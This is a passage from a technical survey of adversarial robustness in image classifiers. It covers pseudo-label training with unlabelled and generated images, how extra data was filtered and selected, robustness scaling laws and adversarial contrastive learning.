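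Uesato and colleagues state that UAT captures over 95% of the improvement that labels would bring. That figure is the ratio of the final accuracies, 54.1% with unlabelled images and 55.5% with labels, and such a ratio would look good even for a method that gained little. From a starting accuracy of 32.5%, the unlabelled images added 21.6 of a possible 23.0 points, or 94%. On SVHN the share is 91%, so the conclusion hardly changes.

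RST comes closest to full supervision on SVHN, where it achieves 96% of the possible gain. SVHN is also the easiest case, because the labeller was wrong on only 1.6% of the extra images. The experiment therefore shows that nearly perfect pseudo-labels are almost as good as real ones, but it does not test poor ones. Carmon and colleagues chose the budget of 4/255 because training at 8/255 gave weak and inconsistent results on this dataset.

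UAT's accuracy fell further with fewer labels, to 51.9% with 2,000 CIFAR-10 labels and 47.7% with 1,000. In short tests with 4,000 labels, under the ℓ2 norm with a budget of 0.435, the gap to full supervision was wider than in the main experiment. UAT reached 66.3%, compared with 70.3% for training with all labels and 47.3% for training on the labelled images alone.

Carmon and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 additional images from the web. RST needed only 8,000 labels to match the robust accuracy of TRADES with all 50,000, and with 2,000 labels its robust accuracy was about two points lower. These figures slightly overstate how well the method works with few labels, because the classifier that picked the web images was trained on all the CIFAR-10 labels.

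### Adding new images to CIFAR-10

Hiding labels measures how much they help, but the practical aim is to do better than training on a fully labelled dataset alone. Both groups kept every CIFAR-10 label and added unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn.

With 500,000 such images, RST reached 62.5% robust accuracy, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. The attack was PGD with 40 steps and five restarts, which Carmon and colleagues had tuned to lower their own network's accuracy as much as possible. Clean accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%.

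Several controls suggest that the extra images caused the gain. When Carmon and colleagues trained TRADES on their own architecture without these images, it overfitted, and even with early stopping it reached only 54.1%. With the extra images they saw no overfitting. Distorting the existing images more strongly did not produce the same gain. AutoAugment, a popular distortion scheme, did not improve adversarial training, and Cutout, which blanks out part of each picture, still left the network below TRADES. The extra images alone do not make a network robust, since ordinary self-training on the same 550,000 images gave 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% under attack.

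UAT's measured gain depends much more on the attack used. Uesato and colleagues added 200,000 images and trained a network of the same architecture as TRADES. Under the 20-step attack it scored 62.2%, five points above TRADES. They then used MultiTargeted, a much stronger attack that aims at each wrong class in turn, with 200 steps and 20 restarts per class. UAT's lead shrank to 0.8 points, with 53.4% against 52.6% for TRADES.

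A network about three times as deep raised UAT's accuracy under the strong attack to 56.3%. Uesato and colleagues presented this as an improvement of almost four points over the previous best. They did not report results for a network of that depth trained without the extra images, so part of the gain may come from size alone. However, the smaller network had low robust accuracy even on its training images, so it may have been too small to make use of the larger dataset.

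Croce and Hein's evaluation with AutoAttack later settled most of the uncertainty about the published networks. Robust accuracy was 59.5% for RST, 56.0% for the deep UAT network and 53.1% for TRADES. RST's result was three points below its reported figure but still more than six points above TRADES. UAT's result barely fell, because its reported figure already came from a strong attack. Under the 20-step attack, the best RST and UAT networks had been about one point apart.

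This comparison does not show that RST's loss is better, because the two groups also used different networks, batch sizes and ways of selecting images. Carmon and colleagues say the comparison cannot separate these causes.

### Certified results

Every figure so far is an upper bound on robust accuracy. Carmon and colleagues also tested whether unlabelled images improve accuracy that comes with a guarantee. They used randomized smoothing, which turns a network into a new classifier that makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, classifies each copy with the network, and returns the most frequent answer.

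Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that such an answer cannot change under small perturbations. If the winning class has probability p over the noise, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function. With σ = 0.25, a radius of 0.435 requires the winning class to come up on about 96% of the noisy copies. Since nobody can compute p exactly, the procedure estimates a lower bound for it from 10,000 copies of each test image.

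To prepare the network, Carmon and colleagues kept the three steps of RST but changed the smoothness loss. In place of the worst perturbation within the budget, they used random noise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N(x,\,\sigma^2 I)}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big)$$

This needs no PGD, so training is much cheaper per step.

At radius 0.435, RST had a certified accuracy of 63.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.6% for the same training without the extra images. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by 2/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 0.435, so the guarantee also covers every ℓ∞ attack of up to 2/255. The best earlier single network with an ℓ∞ guarantee at 2/255 had reached 53.9%. On SVHN, at the same radius, certified accuracy was 65.0% with the core training set alone, 69.7% with the extra images added without labels, and 70.0% with their labels.

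Unlabelled images thus help even when the measurement involves no attack. However, the guarantee covers only a quarter of the usual budget of 8/255, and the smoothed classifier was less accurate on clean images than the adversarially trained one (80.7% against 89.7%).

### Whether smoothness alone would do

If a model mainly learns smoothness from unlabelled images, the pseudo-labels should be unnecessary. Carmon and colleagues tested this with a robust form of VAT, which applied the TRADES smoothness loss to all 550,000 images and the clean loss only to the labelled 50,000. Everything else matched RST, including the architecture and the attack.

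| Method, CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no extra images | 55.4% | 84.9% |
| Robust VAT, extra images without pseudo-labels | 56.5% | 83.2% |
| RST, extra images with pseudo-labels | 62.5% | 89.7% |

The unlabelled images added about one point of robust accuracy without pseudo-labels and seven with them. Carmon and colleagues suggest that a robust network never becomes accurate enough on clean images to learn well from its own predictions, whereas the ordinary labeller is right most of the time. VAT's reward for confident predictions also lowered robust accuracy. On a smaller network, raising the reward's weight from zero to 3 reduced it from 53.6% to 15.4%.

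The UAT experiments agree in part. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, online targets alone (UAT-OT) improved on the labelled-only result by 12.9 points, so smoothness training clearly helps when there are very few labelled images. But with many unlabelled images, fixed targets did significantly better, and combining the two did best. On SVHN, online and fixed targets performed about equally well. The strength of the attack also mattered. UAT-OT beat a version of VAT with a single FGSM step by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on SVHN.

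Pseudo-labels therefore provide information that smoothness training does not, at least on CIFAR-10. A labeller with higher clean accuracy gives the robust network higher clean accuracy too, and robust accuracy can also rise.

### How much label errors matter

Uesato and colleagues measured the effect of wrong pseudo-labels. They trained labellers on 500 to 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, which gave error rates from 48% down to 7%. Each labeller then labelled 16,000 other images, and they used UAT-FT to train models on these and 4,000 correctly labelled images. In a parallel series of experiments, they replaced correct labels with random wrong ones.

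Robust accuracy barely changed as the labeller's error rate rose from 7% to 23%. Even at 48%, it was 6.3 points higher than without unlabelled images. Random errors did slightly less harm, leaving an advantage of 8.0 points when half the labels were wrong. A labeller's mistakes do more harm because they follow a pattern that the new network can learn.

Ordinary training on the same kind of pseudo-labels was far more sensitive to labeller error, losing about 0.78 points of clean accuracy for each additional point of error. This difference is consistent with the smoothness argument.

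Label errors do little harm only up to a point, though. Raising random errors to 50% lowered robust accuracy by up to ten points and left an advantage of eight, so errors on that scale may remove around half of the benefit. Robust accuracy also can't exceed clean accuracy, which would be 52% for a network that faithfully reproduced a labeller with 48% error. Better labels have little effect while robust accuracy is far below this ceiling, but label errors should do more harm as methods improve and robust accuracy approaches it.

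### The case for better pseudo-labels

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They trained a small network, ResNet-10, on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and up to 46,000 pseudo-labelled ones, and varied the number and accuracy of the pseudo-labels separately. For a given number of images, more accurate labels markedly improved both clean and robust accuracy, while poor labels did more damage as their number grew.

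They blamed the way RST assigns labels. Its labeller is trained only on the labelled images and labels all the others in one pass, so it cannot use the unlabelled images to learn the structure of the classes. Such a labeller, trained with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, correctly labelled about 73% of the other images, however many there were.

Retraining the labeller on its own most confident guesses and then labelling the images again raised label accuracy, but each round also reinforces any mistakes the network is confident about. Zhang, Han and colleagues therefore trained two networks together, a technique called co-training. Each network learns from the labelled images in a different order, and a penalty on the unlabelled images pushes the two towards the same answer, so one can correct the other's mistakes.

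Left alone, the networks became practically identical after about 350 passes through the data and had nothing more to teach each other. The remedy was to use adversarial examples to keep them apart. For networks $f_1$ and $f_2$ and an unlabelled image u, the loss includes

$$\lambda_1\, \mathrm{JS}\big(f_1(u), f_2(u)\big) \;+\; \lambda_3\, \mathrm{JS}\big(f_1(u), f_2(u_1')\big)$$

and the same second term with the roles exchanged. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two predictions, and $u_1'$ is a version of u altered to fool $f_1$. The first term asks for agreement on the clean image. The second asks $f_2$ to withstand an image that fools $f_1$, which it could not do if it were an exact copy. A similar term applies to the labelled images.

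One of the two networks then labels all the unlabelled images, and adversarial training proceeds as in RST. The full procedure, robust co-training, labelled 80% to 90% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its accuracy rose with more unlabelled images. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, accuracy rose from about 82% to between 89% and 92%. Robust co-training also had higher robust accuracy than RST on both datasets, under PGD attacks of 5 and 20 steps.

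The two sets of results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. A labeller that is right 73% of the time has an error rate of 27%, just beyond the range in which Uesato and colleagues found a flat curve. Zhang, Han and colleagues also used up to eleven pseudo-labels for every real label, compared with four in the noise experiment, so the real labels had less influence. They also used much smaller networks. Neither group tested these networks with a strong attack, and the size of the effect under AutoAttack is unknown.

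Uesato and colleagues combined UAT with UDA, a semi-supervised method designed to raise clean accuracy, and saw no significant gain in robustness, though they describe this as a less careful experiment. Carmon and colleagues expected semi-supervised training of the labeller to improve RST considerably when there are very few labels, but did not test this.

For the standard CIFAR-10 task, the dispute matters little in practice, because all 50,000 labels are available to train the labeller. Ghosh and colleagues still describe the procedure with a single ordinary labeller and one round of labelling. They are more concerned about computation, because training with a large pseudo-labelled set usually takes two to four times as many passes as plain adversarial training. They attribute this mainly to the added images, which make the gradients vary more.

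## Choosing the extra images: collected, filtered or generated

The two groups that trained robust networks on pseudo-labels in 2019 both took their extra images for CIFAR-10 from a web collection, 80 Million Tiny Images, but filtered it differently. With 500,000 extra images, Carmon and colleagues gained seven points of robust accuracy over TRADES, which uses none. Uesato and colleagues gained a little with 200,000, but with 500,000 their network did worse than TRADES.

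### Two filters for the same collection

Tiny Images contains 79 million pictures, downloaded from image search engines using about 75,000 search words and shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 is a small part of the collection that people checked by hand, rejecting line drawings and pictures with more than one object. Nobody checked the rest, and most of it shows none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The search word is a poor guide to what a picture contains.

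Carmon and colleagues filtered the collection in three steps.

1. They trained a classifier with eleven classes, the ten of CIFAR-10 and one for everything else. The examples of the eleventh class were a million random pictures whose search words do not occur in CIFAR-10.
2. They removed every picture whose pixels nearly matched those of a CIFAR-10 test image, which left 65.8 million.
3. For each of the ten classes, they took the 50,000 pictures that the classifier assigned to it with the most confidence.

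The classifier distinguished CIFAR-10 images from other pictures with 93.8% accuracy. This is too inaccurate for sorting the whole collection, because a 6% error rate would let in about four million irrelevant pictures. Keeping only the pictures with the most confident predictions excludes most of these. Carmon and colleagues guessed that 90% to 95% of their final selection was relevant, although many of the images labelled as frogs or deer showed neither animal.

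Uesato and colleagues relied on the search words instead.

1. They removed near copies of the test images, comparing pictures by a summary of their overall layout rather than pixel by pixel.
2. They kept only pictures whose search word was the name of a class or of a kind of it, such as a breed of dog. About two million were left.
3. An ordinary ten-class classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, gave each picture a probability of belonging to the class its search word suggested. They dropped pictures with a probability below one half.
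4. They took the top 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 pictures in each class, for sets of 100,000, 200,000 and 500,000.

Half of the two million pictures were dogs, and only about 50,000 were deer or frogs. Some classes therefore fell short of 50,000, and Uesato and colleagues filled them with random duplicates. Carmon and colleagues had trouble with the same two classes, so the collection probably does not hold enough frogs and deer for a balanced set of that size.

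The filters also differ in what they can reject. A classifier with an eleventh class can assign a picture to none of the ten, but a ten-class classifier has to divide its probability among them. The ten-class classifier can therefore be confident about a picture that shows something else, and then only the search word can exclude it.

### Why the larger set did harm

The networks in this comparison have the same architecture. The weak attack is FGSM repeated for 20 steps, and the strong one is MultiTargeted.

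| Training images | Clean accuracy | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (TRADES) | 84.9% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| plus 100,000 | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
| plus 200,000 | 85.9% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| plus 500,000 | 78.3% | 58.0% | 49.0% |

The strong attack shows that the largest set made the network less robust than TRADES, although even this set seems to help a little under the weak attack. The network's clean accuracy was also 6.6 points lower than that of TRADES.

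Uesato and colleagues blamed the result on the largest set having more images from outside the CIFAR-10 distribution. They had already measured how much such images lower robust accuracy by repeating their experiment with 4,000 labels. Robust accuracy under the weak attack was 48.6% with 32,000 unlabelled images from their Tiny Images selection, compared with 54.1% with the same number from CIFAR-10. The Tiny Images selection still gave about three quarters of the improvement that the CIFAR-10 images gave over training on the labelled images alone.

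Uesato and colleagues also changed their training procedure to limit the effect. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals using the mean and variance of the current batch. Unusual images distort these statistics, so they passed labelled and unlabelled images through the network separately. They also gave each unlabelled image less weight in the loss, because they suspected that a shift in the kind of image does more harm than wrong labels.

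Their explanation is plausible, but it does not fit one result. When Carmon and colleagues trained on 500,000 almost entirely irrelevant pictures, robust accuracy was no lower than that of a network trained without them. Duplicates, or pictures that look enough like a class to get a confident wrong label, may do more damage than random ones. The filter is the most likely cause, but this is not proven, because the two groups also used different losses and networks and neither trained on the other's selection.

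### How relevant, and how many

To measure the effect of relevance, Carmon and colleagues mixed their selection with random pictures from the collection in different proportions, always 500,000 in total. They trained a smaller network on each mixture and compared it with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone, which had 52.1% robust accuracy under their PGD attack. The gain rose steadily with the relevant share:

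- With no relevant pictures, the gain was negligible.
- With half of them relevant, it was clearly visible.
- At about 80%, it was close to the gain from the full selection.

The last result roughly agrees with their Gaussian model, in which the number of images needed rises by only about half when 80% of them are relevant. Training with random noise for certified robustness was more sensitive to irrelevant images. When 20% or fewer of the extra images were relevant, the network did worse than with no extra images.

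They also varied the number of extra images, training the full-sized network on random subsets of the selection. With 100,000 images, the gain was about half the gain with 500,000. Each doubling appeared to add less than the one before. However, they used the same training settings for every amount, and with 40,000 images the network did worse than TRADES, which they attributed to unsuitable settings. They did not try more than 500,000, partly because the collection had few relevant images left.

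The collection has been unavailable since 2020, when its creators withdrew it and asked researchers to delete their copies. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane had reported that some of its category names were slurs and some of its pictures were offensive. The search words had come from an automatically compiled list of nouns, and the pictures were too many and too small to check by eye.

### Generated images

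A generator can supply as many images as the available compute allows. Most recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step.

*Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), by Gowal and colleagues, used 100 million generated images for CIFAR-10. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the generators were unconditional, meaning they were not given a class to draw. The images therefore have no labels, and a classifier has to supply pseudo-labels, as it does for web images.

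A class-conditional generator produces images of a chosen class, so each image comes with a label and needs no pseudo-labelling. That label can still be wrong, because the image may not show the chosen class. Training such a generator also normally requires a label for every training image. Both web filters from 2019 similarly depended on labels, since they used classifiers trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels. We therefore can't tell from these results how well the extra images would work if only a few thousand labels existed.

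Results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, let us compare collected and generated images on two common networks. The first two rows come from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), the third from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), and the fourth from Gowal and colleagues. The last two come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), by Wang and colleagues. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, under AutoAttack or a slightly stronger combination of attacks.

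| Extra images | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 57.1% |
| collected | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| 1 million generated | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| 100 million generated | 63.4% | 66.1% |
| 20 million from a better generator | 67.3% | – |
| 50 million from a better generator | – | 70.7% |

In 2021, generated images could replace collected ones but hardly improved on them, since it took 100 million to do slightly better than a selection of images from the web. Two years later, 20 million generated images raised the smaller network's score by almost four points. The training recipes also changed between these papers, so the table cannot show how much of the rise is due to the images. But Wang and colleagues present the better generator as the main change in their title, and later experiments support the idea that quality matters.

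### A scaling law with a term for image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effect of image quality directly. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images, using seven generators of different quality. Five of the seven were the same diffusion model run for 5, 6, 7, 10 or 20 steps. With few exceptions, each network saw each image only once, so a larger training set meant more distinct images.

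The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures the quality of generated images by comparing the statistics of their representations in a standard network with those of real images. It is zero when the statistics match. The worst generator had an FID of 35.5 and the best had 1.65.

They then fitted a formula for the test loss. With F for the FID, N for the number of weights and D for the number of training images, it can be written as

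$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{s}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+F)^{t}$$

A, B, E and the exponents are fitted constants. L is the TRADES loss on the test images, so it mixes clean and robust performance. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. The third is the limit that remains however large both become. Poor images do harm by raising this limit and by changing how much each additional image helps.

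Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula to 40 training runs with the best generator, plus runs with three others to determine the effect of F. The formula then predicted the results for two generators not used in the fit. It failed on the worst images, for which they needed a more complicated formula. The two formulas and a third, simpler method led to similar conclusions.

The formula shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more images. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, compared with 6 × N × D for a language model, where D counts words or parts of words. Minimising L under this constraint gives

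$$N^* \propto C^{\,b/(a+b)}, \qquad D^* \propto C^{\,a/(a+b)}$$

where C is the number of operations. For good generators the two exponents are about 0.48 and 0.52. Ten times the computation should therefore go into a network about three times as large and a training set a little more than three times as large. For the worst generator, the simpler method gave 0.73 and 0.27, so most additional computation should go into the network. More bad images are not worth much.

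By this standard, the leading network of 2023 was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million on more images. The smaller network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.6%, about one percentage point higher. Training a network half the best size takes only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss, which can be worthwhile because a smaller network needs less computation each time someone uses it.

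With a larger budget, they reached 73.7%. They trained that network on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different generated images and the CIFAR-10 training set, with one real image for every seven generated ones. The real images may not be essential, since another of their networks, trained only on generated images, still reached 71.7%, with 93.3% clean accuracy.

### The predicted ceiling

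If the generator were perfect (F = 0), the formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, even with unlimited perfect images, reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2023. Their best network needed a little over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extends the fitted curve by a factor of nearly a billion in compute, and the exact ceiling is very uncertain.

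As an independent check, they took the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified after AutoAttack altered them. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, classified the altered versions. The three people were right about 64% of the time on average. If they had also been right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling. The same calculation gives 85.3% for GPT-4.

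People also misclassified some of these images before the attack, though their accuracy was about 25 points higher then. To find the images whose original label no longer fit after the attack, Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four participants gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In about two fifths of these, the network and most of the participants chose the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect changed the object shown.

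Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5% and the human figure 96.5%. The gap is about 17 points with or without them. The study is small, and its participants were not independent of the work. It also does not test how robust people are, because the attack targeted only the network.

### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' network still ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. No method on the list was newer than 2024. This may mean progress has slowed, or only that fewer groups submit their networks.

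The second entry on the leaderboard shows why AutoAttack is a minimum standard. It adds an operation called MeanSparse to the leading network, which removes small variations from the network's internal signals. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, higher than the original network's, but an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers this to 73.10%, below the original. It ranks second because the leaderboard uses the lowest known figure. In another case, the difference between the two kinds of attack was seven points.

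RobustBench marks most networks trained on generated images as using no extra data, because a generator can be trained on CIFAR-10 alone. It marks networks trained on web images as using extra data. But the networks trained on generated images are still trained on up to 300 million more images than an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and generating those images takes compute. A comparison of training methods should therefore also match the number and quality of generated images, which the leaderboard's mark does not show.

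### Images that resemble the test set

Extra images can also raise a score because they resemble the test images, without making the network more robust on photographs in general. Uesato and colleagues measured this effect by accident. In the first version of their paper, they removed only exact copies of test images from the web pictures. When they later removed near copies too, robust accuracy fell by about 0.5 to 2 points in all their experiments. That drop is as large as many differences between neighbouring entries on RobustBench, and its upper end exceeds the 0.8-point improvement over TRADES that their 200,000 images gave under the strong attack.

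A generator trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set cannot copy the test images, but some of its images will still lie close to them. The training and test images come from the same collection and passed the same human checks, and a generator achieves a low FID by matching exactly that kind of picture. The trainer could apply the same check as for web pictures, by removing the generated images closest to the test images and training again.

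Whether this closeness is a fault is debatable. Test accuracy is meant to measure performance on new images from the same source, and a generator that reproduces the source well helps with that. The objection is stronger when someone takes the score as evidence about other photographs. The web images may have had an advantage there because they were more varied, but Carmon and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues tested only on images like those in the original datasets.

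### Training on a selected tenth

Adversarial training on hundreds of millions of images takes a lot of computation, and many of the images may improve the network little. Ghosh and colleagues looked for a small subset of the unlabelled images that would do nearly as well as the whole set. Formally, they want the subset, up to a given size, that gives the final network the highest robust accuracy. They can't try every subset, because each trial would require a full adversarial training run, so they use the rule of thumb that the most useful images should be those near the decision boundary, where the classifier's predictions are split between classes. An image far from the boundary is likely to keep its class under attack anyway.

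Their selection works as follows.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images. The pseudo-label method needs this classifier in any case.
2. Pass every extra image through it and record its latent representation, the list of numbers that the network computes for an image before it decides on a class.
3. Group these representations into clusters, and use the clusters to find the images in the most uncertain regions.
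4. Combine images from these regions with a share of other images, up to the chosen limit.
5. Give the selected images their pseudo-labels and run adversarial training on them and the labelled images.

They tried two clustering methods for step 3. K-means gives each cluster a centre and assigns every point to the nearest one, so a point almost as close to a second centre lies between two clusters. A Gaussian mixture gives each point a probability of belonging to each cluster, and a point is uncertain if no cluster is clearly the most probable. A simpler scheme skips the clustering and picks the images on which the classifier's prediction is least confident. K-means worked best.

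The other images in step 4 prevent the network from overfitting to the boundary, because the uncertain images alone include few typical examples of any class.

With this selection, Ghosh and colleagues reached nearly the same robust accuracy using a fifth to a tenth of the extra images. On SVHN, a tenth of the generated images was enough. Total running time was about a third to a quarter of that needed to train on the full set until the network stopped improving, because the network also needed fewer passes through the smaller set.

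Selection still requires generating all the images first and then discarding most of them. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned a diffusion model to produce only the images needed, using an additional loss that steers it towards uncertain regions. The version guided by k-means again did best. They also applied their methods to a COVID-related medical task.

Their rule is almost the opposite of the one used in 2019, when both groups kept the images a classifier was most confident about. The difference makes sense because in an unfiltered web collection, an image the classifier is unsure about usually shows none of the classes. When a filter or a good generator has left few irrelevant images, such an image is more likely to be a difficult example of one of the classes. But its pseudo-label is also more likely to be wrong, so the method depends on the quality of the first classifier.

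Using fewer images is consistent with the scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues, which describes images drawn at random from a generator and predicts that each further image adds less than the one before. If many of those images are far from the boundary, a smaller set of carefully chosen images can replace a large number of them. Experiments on small networks cannot show whether a selected tenth would also be enough for a network of record size trained on hundreds of millions of images.

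## Adversarial contrastive learning: attacking a model that has no labels

Every method described so far needs some labelled images, if only to train the classifier that assigns the pseudo-labels. Contrastive learning trains an encoder without labels, and in 2020 two groups combined it with adversarial training. Labels are needed only afterwards, to train a classifier on the encoder's features, and the reported robustness depends heavily on how that classifier is trained.

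### Ordinary encoders have almost no robustness

Self-supervised training alone does not make an encoder robust. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, tested seven public self-supervised encoders and one supervised network, all ResNet-50s. All eight were trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, without adversarial training. A linear classifier on top of each encoder predicted the class from its features. The table gives the accuracy of five of the eight networks under PGD with 40 steps.

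| Network | Clean images | Budget 0.25 | Budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 68.9% | 26.8% | 0.2% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 25.9% | 0.1% |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 42.6% | 0.8% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 42.6% | 1.2% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 35.4% | 0.3% |

Çağatan and colleagues give no unit for the budgets. They are presumably on the 0–255 pixel scale, which would make the larger budget an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10.

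They conclude that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust than the supervised network. This is based on each network's average accuracy over 34 attacks, which ranges from 32% to 41%. Many of those attacks are weak. One changes a single pixel and leaves every network above 66% accuracy. Under PGD with the larger budget, none of the eight networks exceeds 1.2%. With the smaller budget, three of the seven self-supervised encoders do worse than the supervised network.

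*Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) reports the opposite ranking for networks trained on CIFAR images. Contrastive encoders trained without labels lost more accuracy than supervised ones under FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. Their features also separated the classes less clearly. On CIFAR-10, the distance between classes was 1.19 times the spread within a class, compared with 1.98 times when the contrastive loss used labels.

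The ranking matters little in practice when none of the networks withstands a proper attack. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and measured 91.3% clean accuracy, but only 0.6% under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Researchers can make a trained encoder robust by fine-tuning it, as they have done with CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures. The two 2020 methods instead use adversarial examples from the start of training.

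### The contrastive loss

Both methods build on SimCLR, which trains an encoder as follows.

1. Distort each image in the batch twice, at random, to get two views of it. The distortions crop the image, mirror it, and change or remove its colours.
2. Pass each view through the encoder and then through a small extra network, the projector, which outputs 128 numbers.
3. Compare these outputs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
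4. Update both networks to reduce the loss below.

For one view, the loss, often called InfoNCE, is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

Here $s_+$ is the similarity to the other view of the same image (the positive), and each $s_k$ is the similarity to a view of a different image (a negative). The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

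This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for a multiple-choice question about which other view comes from the same image. In a batch of 512 images, each view has one right answer and 1,022 wrong ones.

The negatives also rule out the trivial solution in which the network gives every image the same output, which TRADES needs labels to prevent. With identical outputs, all the candidates would be equally likely, so the loss would be high.

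### Maximising the loss without a label

In supervised training, the attacker raises the loss on the correct class. In contrastive learning, the other view of the same image takes the place of the correct class, and nobody has to supply it. The attacker can therefore use PGD with only the loss replaced. Qi and Shah (2022), in *Adversarial Pretraining of Self-Supervised Deep Networks*, write the resulting training problem as

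$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(v + \delta,\; v',\; \text{negatives};\; \theta\big)$$

where v and v′ are the two views of image x.

To see what the attack does, take a temperature of 0.5 and just two negatives. Before the attack, the view has a similarity of 0.9 to its positive and 0.1 to each negative:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{1.8}}{e^{1.8}+e^{0.2}+e^{0.2}} = -\log\frac{6.05}{8.49} \approx 0.34$$

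Suppose that the attack lowers the similarity to the positive to 0.2 and raises the similarity to one of the negatives to 0.6, while the other stays at 0.1:

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{0.4}}{e^{0.4}+e^{1.2}+e^{0.2}} = -\log\frac{1.49}{6.03} \approx 1.40$$

The probability of the right match has fallen from 71% to 25%, and the wrong image now has 55%. The loss is higher than random guessing among three candidates would give (log 3, or about 1.10).

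The derivatives of the loss show how the attack divides its effort. If $p_+$ and $p_k$ are the probabilities of the candidates, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_+} = -\frac{1-p_+}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_k} = \frac{p_k}{\tau}$$

At the start of the example, the loss is twice as sensitive to the positive as to either negative (0.58 against 0.29). As the view moves closer to one negative, the pull towards that negative grows, reaching 1.10 at the end, compared with 0.40 for the other.

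It is unclear whether the pull towards other images matters much for training. Kim and colleagues also tried attacks that only move a view away from its positive. When these attacks used squared distance, the encoder had almost the same robust accuracy as with the contrastive loss (40.1% against 40.3%) and higher clean accuracy (88.4% against 83.7%). But when they used cosine similarity, robust accuracy was only 9.3%.

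### RoCL

Kim and colleagues named their method robust contrastive learning, or RoCL. It makes a perturbed version of one view with seven PGD steps at 8/255, then trains the encoder to place it close to both clean views. With $v_{\text{adv}}$ for the perturbed view, the training loss is

$$L\big(v, \{v', v_{\text{adv}}\}\big) + \lambda\, L\big(v_{\text{adv}}, \{v'\}\big)$$

The first term has two positives, and their exponentials are added in the fraction, so the pull on each is proportional to its own exponential. With similarities of 0.9 to the clean positive and 0.2 to the perturbed one, the pull on the perturbed view is only about a quarter as strong as the pull on the clean one. The second term acts on the perturbed view directly, but Kim and colleagues weighted this term by a λ of only 1/256.

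In the second term, comparing the perturbed view with v′, a clean view with different distortions, gave 4 to 7 points more robust accuracy than comparing it with v, the clean view it was made from.

Training for 1,000 passes through CIFAR-10 took about 42 hours on two graphics cards. Afterwards, a classifier replaces the projector.

### The three variants of ACL

*Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares three ways of putting perturbed views into SimCLR. The method, called adversarial contrastive learning (ACL), uses five PGD steps during pre-training.

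| Variant | Views that the loss compares |
|---|---|
| Adversarial-to-adversarial (A2A) | perturbed v with perturbed v′ |
| Adversarial-to-standard (A2S) | perturbed v with clean v′ |
| Dual stream (DS) | clean v with clean v′, plus perturbed v with perturbed v′ |

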